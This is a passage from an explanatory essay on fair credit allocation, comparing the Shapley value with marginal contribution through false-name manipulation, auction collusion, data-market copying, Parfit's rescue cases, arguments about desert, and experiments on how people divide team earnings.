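The Shapley value rewards the same move, though less generously. Two partners in a venture worth 300 get 150 each. If one of them gives a newcomer a veto, the venture needs all three people, and each gets 100. The partner and the newcomer now have 200 between them, so the partner gains if the newcomer hands over more than 50. Burnat and Davidson (2026) give the general formula in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. If one of $n$ indispensable partners splits into $k$, those $k$ together get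 $nk/(n+k-1)$ times what the original partner got. Any rule that pays every listed name its exact Shapley value therefore sometimes rewards people for splitting.

If the veto is a formality that the organiser can ignore, the newcomer does nothing and should count as a null member. But if the newcomer holds the only key to the partner's equipment, the original two can't earn 300 by themselves, so $v$ has changed. To undo the effect, the organiser would have to know what the two could have earned before they handed over the key.

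Splitting can also backfire. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) describes a voter whose Shapley value falls from 1/2 to a total of 1/6 after it splits into five. This happens, for example, if two parties have five seats each and a bill needs six votes. If one party breaks up into five independent members, the other needs only one of them to pass the bill. The intact party then turns a losing group into a winning one unless it arrives first, so its value is 5/6 and the five members share the remaining 1/6.

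### Joining forces

Joining forces is the reverse of splitting. In the workshop, the employer needs either Clara or Dan for a job worth 100. The table compares this with a job that needs both of them, and shows what the two workers get in total:

| Who the job needs | Marginal contribution: apart | As a unit | Shapley value: apart | As a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer and either worker | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 50 |
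| Employer and both workers | 200 | 100 | 66.7 | 50 |

Two interchangeable workers gain by combining under both rules, because the employer can no longer do without them. Two workers who are each needed lose by combining, because they then hold one veto instead of two.

Horn and Wolinsky (1988) found the same pattern in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, which models a firm bargaining with two groups of workers. Before bargaining, the groups form a joint union if they are substitutes and separate unions if they are complements.

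A short calculation shows when two members $i$ and $j$ do better apart. Under marginal contribution, their total when apart minus their total as a unit is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) - v(N \setminus \{j\}) + v(N \setminus \{i,j\}).$$

This is positive if $i$ and $j$ are complements once everyone else is present. For Clara and Dan in the top row, it is 100 − 100 − 100 + 0 = −100.

Under the Shapley value, in a team of three, $i$ and $j$ together get two thirds of the synergy of all three members if they enter separately and half if they enter as a unit. Their shares of every other synergy stay the same, so the difference is one sixth of the synergy of all three. In the top row that synergy is −100, so the workers gain 16.7 by combining. When Ana enters twice alongside Ben, the synergy of the three names is +100, so she gains 16.7 by splitting.

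The two rules can therefore give the same people opposite incentives. For example, the team of three identical members earns 60 with one member, 90 with two and 100 with all three. If two members combine into one, their total marginal contribution rises from 20 to 40, but their total Shapley value falls from 66.7 to 65.

### False names in auctions

VCG has the same weakness, because a bidder's net gain is a marginal contribution. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) gives an example with two items. One bidder values each item at 7 and the pair at 14. A rival wants only the pair and values it at 12. Under one name, the first bidder wins both items and pays 12. If the bidder instead bids 7 for each item under a separate name, each name pays 12 − 7 = 5, for a total of 10. The names are complements, since neither could beat the rival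 without the other.

Yokoo and colleagues prove that no efficient auction can rule this out while keeping honesty best for everyone. The same numbers show why:

1. Suppose two separate bidders each want a different item and value it at 7. Either would still win with any bid above 5, so a truthful auction can't charge them more than about 5 each.
2. A single bidder who values both items at 7 could pose as these two and pay about 10. To prevent this, the auction must charge that bidder no more than about 10 under one name.
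3. Now suppose the bidder values each item at only 5.5. The rival should win, because 12 is more than 11. But the bidder can claim to value each item at 7, win both, and pay about 10 for items worth 11.

Bidders don't gain from using false names under VCG if they are substitutes in what they add to the total surplus, according to both their reports and their true values. Buyers of complementary work don't have this protection. For example, on the route of free links, where VCG pays every owner 1, an owner who registers one link as two shorter ones gets 2.

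Bidders who are substitutes can still collude. In another of Yokoo and colleagues' examples, two bidders each value their favourite item at 10, the other item at 9 and the pair at 18. If both bid honestly, each wins their favourite and pays 8. If each claims to want only their favourite, they win the same items and pay nothing.

Colluders have to divide their gains, and a quarrel over the split could break up the group. Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key, in *A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions*, studied VCG auctions of identical items where each extra item is worth less to a bidder than the one before. The colluders do best if one of them bids for the whole group and the rest bid zero. Dividing the gains by the Shapley value is then always in the core, which means no subgroup has a reason to break away. When a customer buys a route through a network, the core can be empty, which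 makes collusion harder to sustain. But owners whose links all lie on a single route can always find a stable division.

### Misreporting together

Groups can also exploit VCG when they share the cost of a service. In an example from Moulin and Shenker, access costs 3 for one user, 5 for two and 6 for three. The first user values it at 4 and the other two at 1.2 each. If everyone is honest, VCG serves only the first user, who pays 3 and gains 1.

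Now suppose the other two both claim a value of 4. The reported surplus is 12 − 6 = 6 with all three users and 8 − 5 = 3 with any two, so each user's reported gain is 3 and each pays 1. The first user really gains 3 and the other two gain 0.2 each. All three are better off, but they pay only 3 towards a cost of 6, and whoever covers the deficit loses 3. The true surplus falls from 1 to 0.4.

The two liars have to trust each other, because if only one of them claimed 4, that user would pay 1.8 for something worth 1.2. But under VCG, one user can also lower another's charge without any coordination. In the earlier example, two users both value access at 5 and each pays 3. If the first user claims 7 instead, that user still pays 3, but the other's charge falls to 2 and the deficit grows from 2 to 3.

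Moulin and Shenker prove that their Shapley mechanism resists such deals. No group can misreport in a way that helps one of its members without hurting another. In the three-user example, everyone's first price is 2. The two users with low values could keep the first user's price at 2 by accepting, but each would then pay 2 for something worth 1.2 to them.

This guarantee doesn't cover groups whose members pay one another. Suppose access costs 6 for one user and 8 for two, and the users value it at 9 and 3.9. If the second user is truthful, they decline a price of 4, which leaves the first paying 6. If the second user lies and accepts, they lose 0.1, but the first saves 2 and can easily compensate them. In this case the lie also raises the total surplus from 3 to 4.9.

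When a team already knows $v$ and only has to divide the proceeds, colleagues might instead try to change the record of who achieved what. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (Basteck and Huettner, 2023) gives the example of a company that advertises through search, display and email. Suppose the managers of search and email credit 12 of their joint results to email alone. The recorded value rises by 12 for email by itself and for email with display, but stays the same for email with search. Email's Shapley value rises by 6 and search's falls by 6, so the two managers gain nothing overall.

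Marginal contribution doesn't give this protection. If the same managers lower the recorded value of email without search by 12, search's marginal contribution rises by 12 and email's stays the same.

The Shapley value is vulnerable to manipulation if the managers can also distort how they work with outsiders. If they raise the recorded value of email alone by 12 but leave its value alongside display ads unchanged, display seems to add less, and the two managers gain 2 at its expense. Except in teams of two, equal division is the only balanced and symmetric rule that resists this as well. Basteck and Huettner show that resistance to the first kind of manipulation can partly replace additivity in justifying the Shapley value. They also need budget balance, symmetry, the null-member axiom, and a requirement that no group gains when its own value falls and nothing else changes.

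### False identities and shared costs

A mechanism that resists collusion can still be vulnerable to false names. Suppose a service costs 100 however many people use it, and two users value it at 70 and 45. Under the Shapley mechanism, the second user declines a price of 50, the first then declines a price of 100, and nobody gets the service. If the first user enters under two names, the price falls to 33.3 per name. The first user then pays 66.7 in total and gains 3.3, and the second gains 11.7.

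False names can do much more damage under VCG. A user who values the same service at 10 could enter under two names and claim a value of 100 under each. Either claim alone would justify the service's cost of 100, so neither adds to the cost and the user pays nothing. The organiser then spends 100 to provide something worth 10.

Mazorra (2024), in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, asks whether it is worth preventing false names altogether, measuring loss as the cost of the service plus the value lost by those left out. Suppose a deterministic mechanism treats all names alike, is truthful, never runs a deficit, gives nobody a reason to use false names and meets some technical conditions. With $n$ users, its loss can be more than $(n+1)/2$ times the smallest possible. The Shapley mechanism's loss is at most $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$ times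 the smallest possible, even when people use false names, as long as they avoid strategies that are never better and sometimes worse than another. With ten users, these factors are 5.5 and about 2.9. An organiser who cares about the total loss may therefore do better to tolerate false names, even if some users pay less than they should.

### Markets for data

Researchers who study data markets have examined duplicates most closely, because sellers can copy a dataset at almost no cost. In *A Marketplace for Data*, Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar (2018) consider buyers who pay for more accurate predictions. Two sellers with identical data are in the same position as Ana and Ben, so the leave-one-out score gives both zero, which Agarwal et al. call "clearly undesirable". The Shapley value, however, rewards a seller who enters the same data twice.

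Agarwal and colleagues prove that a market with anonymous sellers can't both pay out everything and deter copying, because one seller using two names looks the same as two separate sellers. If three sellers with identical data should get 33.3 each, then one of two such sellers can get 66.7 by using two names.

Their solution multiplies each Shapley value by a penalty that grows with the data's similarity to other data on sale. To deter copying in every case, the penalty must at least halve the payment per name for each exact copy. Two honest sellers with identical data worth 100 then get at most 25 each, and at least 50 goes undistributed. If one of them adds a copy under the mildest penalty that meets this condition, each of the three names has a Shapley value of 33.3 and receives a quarter of it, or 8.3. The copier's total falls from 25 to 16.7, but the honest seller's falls further, from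 25 to 8.3. The rule keeps symmetry, the null-member axiom and additivity, up to a small estimation error, and gives up only budget balance.

Another option is to change how much weight a rule gives to groups of each size. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) finds that rules tend to resist copying better when they put more weight on what a member adds to medium-sized and large groups. Leave-one-out is the extreme case, with all the weight on the largest group. The Banzhaf value lies between leave-one-out and the Shapley value, because it gives every group equal weight. It pays Ana and Ben 50 each. If Ana enters twice, each of the three names adds 100 to only one of the four possible groups of the other names. Each name therefore gets 25, so Ana still has 50, but the total paid falls from 100 to 75.

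*Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (2023) changes how the market calculates a group's value, so that data can't earn credit just for being correlated with other data. According to the paper, this resists copying and still pays out the full amount.

Burnat and Davidson group similar data together, calculate Shapley values for the groups and then divide each group's value among the names in it. They tested this with eight simulated providers of training data. The table shows a cheating provider's payment as a multiple of what honesty would have earned:

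| What the provider does | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Shapley, similar data grouped | Shapley, owners known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the data among three names | 0.41 | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Also adds exact copies | 0.35 | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Grouping removes the gain from copying but not from splitting, because the pieces of a split dataset don't resemble one another. To detect splitting, the market would need other evidence that different names belong to the same provider. Loosening the similarity test doesn't solve the problem, because it can group independent providers together, and in one version of the experiment the gain from splitting rose to 1.84. The leave-one-out results varied greatly between runs.

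*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) deals with splitting by treating each data point as a member and paying each provider the sum of its points' Shapley values. A provider's total pay is then the same however it divides its data among names. When a market instead treats each provider's whole dataset as one member, splitting raises a provider's pay on average if the benefit of extra data falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it often does in machine learning. The same pattern made it better for two members to stay apart in the team earning 60, 90 or 100. But paying by the data point doesn't stop providers from adding copies, because each copy is a new point.

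If it is known which data came first, the market can give up symmetry instead. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) averages only over orders in which originals arrive before the data derived from them, and can also give some contributors more weight than others. If Ben's work is a copy of Ana's, she then gets 100 and he gets nothing. The payments still add up to 100, but the result depends on a reliable record of who copied whom.

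*Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to news publishers whose reporting appears in AI-generated answers. It breaks articles into facts and comments and records who published each one and when. Averaging over all orders splits the payment for a fact equally among its publishers, while using only the order of publication gives the whole payment to the first. In answers to 1,974 search queries about a heavily covered war, an average of 22.4 publishers had carried each cited news fact, so most publishers would have had a marginal contribution of zero. Large established outlets received 42% of the money under equal sharing and 46–50% when the first publisher received the whole payment.

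The choice of rule mattered only when the researchers compared each cited fact or comment with the whole collection of articles, where only 27% had a single publisher. When they used just the articles retrieved for each answer, 86% seemed to have a single publisher, and the rules paid almost the same amounts.

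## Whether zero is a fair reward for a replaceable person

Many people would find it unfair to pay Ana and Ben nothing, even if doing so had no bad effects on reporting, budgets or recruitment. Nuño Sempere's online post *Shapley values* gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus separately at about the same time. If either had never lived, the world would still have had calculus from the other. Each therefore has a marginal contribution (Sempere calls this "counterfactual impact") of zero, even though together they account for all of it.

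The complaint about zero pay is serious because marginal contributions depend on how we group people. Newton and Leibniz get the whole value of calculus if we treat them as a single member, but nothing if we treat them separately, even though nobody else has a claim to that value. Sempere adds that rescaling can't fix this. When marginal contributions add up to too much, we can shrink them all in proportion, but zero multiplied by any number is still zero. The Shapley value gives each man half, as it does with Ana and Ben.

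A defender of marginal contribution can reply that zero correctly measures how much worse off we would be without this person, which is a separate question from what reward is fair. Sempere mentions the Iodine Global Network, a charity that promotes iodised salt. If another organisation would have taken its place, its marginal contribution is zero and its Shapley value is half the benefit. Half may be the right amount of credit, but a donor wants to know how many more people will get iodised salt because of a gift, and that number is zero if the other organisation would reach the same people anyway.

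### Seven applicants for one post

In another of Sempere's examples, an organisation has a post in which someone can produce 100, and seven equally qualified applicants would otherwise be idle. This is the workshop again, with seven workers instead of two. With $n$ applicants, the organisation's Shapley value is again $100n/(n+1)$, and each applicant's is $100/(n(n+1))$. For seven applicants, that makes 87.5 and 1.79. Sempere's figures of 85.71 and 2.38 are the ones for six. (The post also guesses that the organisation's share is $(n-1)/n$, but this would give it nothing when there is only one applicant, and Sempere correctly gives it half in that case.)

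One of these seven applicants does all the work and receives 1.79. The other six do none and also receive 1.79 each, or 10.7 in total. Symmetry requires equal shares because the Shapley value depends on what people could add, not on what they did. Newton and Leibniz both did the work, so their claim to a share is much more appealing than that of someone who only could have done it.

The result also depends heavily on whom we count as members. If we count only the organisation and the person it hired, each gets 50. Adding six idle people to the list cuts the hired person's share to 1.79 and their marginal contribution from 100 to zero.

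People can't collect a full share from every post just by being available for all of them. Adding up the shares would give an applicant who was turned down for 56 such posts 56 × 1.79 ≈ 100 for doing nothing. But shares can be added this way only if a group's earnings from all the posts together equal the sum of its earnings from each one, and they don't, because one applicant can't fill 56 posts at once. A single calculation covering all the posts would give the applicant less.

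### Parfit's rescue missions

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics" that people shouldn't choose what to do based on their share of a total. Sempere's second post, *Shapley Values II* (2020), quotes several of his cases. In the first, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform can lift them out. You could be one of the four, or go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place.

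In the second case, there is no fifth person, so all hundred will die unless you join. If you go elsewhere, you can save fifty others. The table shows your equal share of the lives saved and the number you add compared with doing nothing:

| Case and choice | Your share | What you add | Lives saved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, join the platform | 25 | 0 | 100 |
| First, go elsewhere | 10 | 10 | 110 |
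| Second, join the platform | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Second, go elsewhere | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Someone who wants the largest share makes the wrong choice both times, standing on a platform that others could fill without them and leaving one that can't work without them. They would choose correctly in both cases if they looked at what they add instead.

Calculating the Shapley value for the platform alone leads to the same mistakes. Each of the five possible rescuers gets 20 in the first case, which is more than 10, and each of the four rescuers gets 25 in the second, which is less than 50. Sempere replies that the calculation should include what you could do elsewhere. Your Shapley value is then higher for the better choice in both cases. In the first, it is 28 if the rescuers save 110 people and 26 if they save 100. In the second, it is 62.5 if you join and 50 if you don't.

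However, this success has little to do with the Shapley value. Sempere's two calculations for each case differ only in what the full team achieves, and any increase in that total is split equally among everyone's Shapley values. Dividing the whole total equally would pass the same test, since 110/5 is more than 100/5. Anyone who can work out the two totals can choose the larger one.

In Parfit's third rescue case, five people stand on the platform although four would be enough, so none of them individually makes a difference. Parfit argues that joining in can still be right, even if it helps nobody by itself, when it belongs to a group of actions that together help others. Similarly, we can say that Newton and Leibniz together gave the world calculus, even though either one alone would have been enough. This supports the complaint that zero is unfair, but it doesn't tell us how to divide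 a reward between them. Parfit's first two cases also show that a fair division may be a poor guide to action.

### Settled and open decisions

Sempere argued that people who care only about their own marginal contribution can end up with a bad result. Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. One project costs $2,000 and is worth 15, and two others cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 each. If both give to the large project, each has a marginal contribution of 15, and neither wants to switch to a project worth 10. Together they produce 15 when they could have produced 20. Each has a Shapley value of 7.5 on the large project and 10 on the small ones, so people who compare Shapley values would choose the small projects.

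The philosopher Toby Ord, in a comment quoted in Sempere's *Shapley Values II*, pointed out that this argument assumes Alice and Bob are deciding together. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 to the large project, Alice can create 15 by completing it or 10 by giving elsewhere. If she compares her Shapley value of 7.5 with 10, she will give elsewhere and create 5 less than she could have. Ord suggested treating settled decisions as part of the circumstances and using the Shapley value only among people whose decisions are still open. Alice is then the only member, so her Shapley value equals her marginal contribution, 15. Ord would treat Bob's decision as settled even before he pays if Alice knows that he will support the project for family reasons.

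Sempere answered that Alice would be easy to exploit if she always took other people's commitments as given. If Bob loves the large project, he can commit his money early and draw hers away from better charities. Sempere would therefore sometimes treat people's choices as open even after they have decided. In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, Manheim makes a similar point about large funders, who deal with one another repeatedly. Even a funder that gives last this year influences what others do next year. This is a good reason for Alice to be careful if she expects to meet Bob again, but it applies much less in a one-off emergency such as the flooded mine.

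Another online post, *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, defends marginal contribution against a version of Parfit's second case in which each of the four rescuers could save fifty people alone. Together they save 100 people if they all join the platform and 200 if they all go elsewhere. The post replies that people have to think through what would happen if they acted differently. If one rescuer leaves, the platform is useless, so the other three should leave too, and the first person's departure raises the total from 100 to 200. But this works only if the others find out in time, so the rescuers need to talk to each other, as the vaccine teams did. If they must choose separately and each expects the rest to join, each will think that leaving would save 50 people instead of 100, so they will all stay.

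### When replaceable people do harm

Zero seems even less acceptable when people do harm. In another case that Sempere takes from Parfit, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. Each shooter's marginal contribution to the death is zero, but the Shapley value makes each responsible for half of it. In a similar example from Sempere, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early language model, and the first release alone would do all the damage. Each person's marginal contribution is again zero, but their Shapley value is a tenth of the damage.

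If a court fined people their marginal contribution to the harm, any two offenders could avoid a fine by acting together. Fines based on the Shapley value would always cover the damage, but each person's fine would fall as more people took part. With a hundred offenders, each would pay 1% of the damage.

Blame isn't a fixed amount, so we can hold both shooters fully responsible for the death. In *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, Behrle distinguishes money, which one person can have only if another doesn't, from blame and praise, which don't have this limit. This distinction weakens the example of Newton and Leibniz as an argument about pay, because we can give each of them full credit for inventing calculus, but they couldn't both have all of a $100 prize.

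Paying people their marginal contributions can reward a group that achieves nothing overall. Sempere imagines that one person kills someone and another brings the victim back to life, which the victim values at 100. The killer's marginal contribution is zero, because the rescuer would undo the harm, and the rescuer's is 100. Ozzie Gooen pointed out that the two could repeat this and collect 100 each time. The killer's Shapley value is −50 and the rescuer's is 50, so together they would gain nothing.

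### Whether people deserve their marginal product

The economists John Bates Clark and Gregory Mankiw and the philosophers David Miller and Thomas Mulligan are among those who think that people deserve to be paid according to what they contribute. Behrle attacks the use of this view to justify large inequalities in pay, but first sets out the case for it. The case starts from the principle that what we get out of an enterprise should match what we put in. On this view, an economy exists to benefit people, so what a worker puts in is the benefit their work brings to others. The usual measure is the worker's marginal revenue product, the market value of the output that would be lost if they left and the firm reorganised everyone else in the best way. We can also read it as a measure of how important the worker was in causing the output.

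On this view, someone whose departure wouldn't reduce the firm's revenue deserves nothing, however hard they work. But the definition of marginal revenue product assumes that the firm doesn't hire a replacement, so only colleagues can make a worker redundant. The person who got the job ahead of six rivals therefore has a marginal revenue product of 100, while Ana's is still zero if she and Ben are both on the team.

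In Behrle's main counterexample, a hundred workers build a magic house that multiplies any wheat inside it by a hundred. Each brings some mud or thatch, and the house would have been built without any one person's contribution. Then 99 of them put in one bushel each, and the last, who is a better farmer, puts in ten. They end up with 10,900 bushels. The last worker's marginal product is 1,000 bushels, and each of the others' is 100.

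These marginal products add up to exactly 10,900, so there is no deficit or surplus. But nobody receives anything for building the house, which accounts for 99% of the wheat, because each person's building work was redundant. Behrle argues that the last worker can't deserve ten times as much as the others, because they all built the house equally. One rough calculation in the paper makes the division about half as unequal.

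The Shapley value gives the builders some credit, but how much depends on how many of them the house needs:

| Rule | Best farmer | Each of the others | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Shapley value, if the house needs any 50 workers | 563 | 104 | 5.4 |
| Shapley value, if it needs any 99 | 127 | 109 | 1.2 |

Behrle doesn't recommend the Shapley value for a whole economy. Nobody could calculate it, and it would require us to say what an analyst at an investment bank would add as the first person in the economy, or the thousandth. That job couldn't exist in such a small economy. That objection is much weaker for a team like the three adventurers, because smaller groups of them could have worked without the rest.

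Behrle thinks real economies resemble the house. A television is worth nothing without electricity, transport, shops and programmes, so if the people who provide any one of these stopped work, a television worker's marginal product would fall to zero. The size of that marginal product therefore mostly reflects facts about other people, and Behrle argues that people can deserve something only to the extent that it reflects facts about themselves.

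A highly paid worker might reply that they also deserve credit for making others more productive. Behrle answers that one person's effect on others is usually small. A single road worker, for example, hardly matters, even though road workers as a group matter enormously. An extra worker may even lower what colleagues add. In the team that earns 60, 90 or 100 with one, two or three members, the third member reduces the marginal contribution of each of the other two from 30 to 10. On this view, most of the gain from working together is not due to any individual, and Behrle sees no objection based on contribution to sharing it equally.

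This seems a strong argument against treating marginal product as a complete measure of what someone deserves. But it doesn't establish how much a replaceable person should get, and Behrle says it doesn't directly undermine other reasons for unequal pay. Groves wanted honest reports from his managers, and whether they deserve their bonuses doesn't matter for that purpose.

Neither rule accounts for effort. In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere describes a charitable project that needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter hears about it and phones Anna, who provides all the money and time. In another version, Pamela phones Anna, and each of them provides half the money and time. The project needs the phone call both times, so Peter and Pamela have the same marginal contribution and the same Shapley value, which is half the project's value. Anyone who thinks rewards should follow effort will find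 this unfair to Pamela.

### How people divide the money

Experimenters have asked people with nothing at stake to divide a team's earnings. In the most relevant study, *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (2020), de Clippel and Rozen told participants what a team of three could earn together and what each pair could earn. No member could earn anything alone. The participants then divided the full team's earnings in seven such games.

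The study had three versions. In the first, the members won objects, such as bicycle parts, in a quiz, and groups earned money by combining them. In the second, the computer handed out the same objects at random. In both, one randomly chosen decision determined how much real money the members received. The third version used imaginary musicians who could play as a duo or a trio, with all amounts ten times larger. In the three versions, 89, 112 and 85 participants made decisions, most of them probably students. De Clippel and Rozen left out 12 people who gave unequal amounts to three identical members.

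One of the games is the workshop with different numbers. The first member and either of the others can earn $40, the other two can earn nothing together, and all three also earn $40. The participants had to hand out the whole $40, but they were free to give all of it to the first member, which is also the only division in the core. The table divides the musicians' amounts by ten:

| Rule or average choice | Indispensable member | Each replaceable member |
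|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | $40 | $0 |
| Shapley value | $26.67 | $6.67 |
| Equal split | $13.33 | $13.33 |
| Participants, quiz | $17.70 | $11.15 |
| Participants, random objects | $18.33 | $10.84 |
| Participants, musicians | $21.69 | $9.16 |

On average, people gave the replaceable members more than their Shapley value, and far more than zero. De Clippel and Rozen found that the average choices in all the games were close to

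$$\delta \times \text{Shapley value} + (1-\delta) \times \text{equal split},$$

with a weight $\delta$ of 0.37 in each of the first two versions and 0.61 for the musicians. It made almost no difference whether the members had earned their objects or received them by chance. The journal version, de Clippel and Rozen (2022), also describes the choices as a mixture of these two rules.

But participants also paid people who contributed nothing. In another game, two members could earn $60 and the third added nothing to any group. The third member still received an average of $11.34, $13.00 and $9.54 in the three versions, and only about three in ten participants gave them nothing. So participants probably gave replaceable members some of their money out of a general preference for equality. As a share of the total, a replaceable member received between 5 and 9 percentage points more than a useless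 one, which is a fairly modest recognition of what they could have done.

These games leave out Ana and Ben's situation, in which each person can do the job alone. d'Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, included earnings for people working alone in two online experiments, with 75 and 74 workers, about three friends who earn 60 pieces of gold in a video game. In one game, any two of the friends can earn all 60 without the third, so each friend is redundant. One friend would earn 40 alone and the others 10 each, which gives Shapley values of 30, 15 and 15. Fourteen participants instead chose something close to 40, 10 and 10, the amounts each friend would earn alone. At least 25 chose an equal split in every game of the first experiment.

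In some games in the second experiment, two friends had equal Shapley values although only one of them could earn anything alone. Participants tended to favour the friend who could, so mixtures of the Shapley value and equal division described their choices poorly. They usually treated identical members alike, but they didn't follow additivity, and only 11% of their divisions gave a useless member nothing.

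Both studies suggest that most people wouldn't pay replaceable members nothing, but only the first gives much support to the Shapley value. Participants in both had to hand out all the money, so the results can't show whether people would accept zero for Ana and Ben if an owner kept the 100, as would usually happen under VCG.

People may also care more about what members put in than about what they add to the output, however that is calculated. Fischbacher, Kairies-Schwarz and Stefani (2017), in *Non-additivity and the Salience of Marginal Productivities*, asked outsiders to divide the output of teams, which wasn't always the sum of what each member contributed. Most of the outsiders rewarded members for their inputs, not for how much those inputs increased the output. If Ana and Ben have worked equally hard, this standard gives them 50 each, as the Shapley value does. If Ana does the job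 while Ben waits in case she needs him, it gives her everything, but the Shapley value still gives him half.
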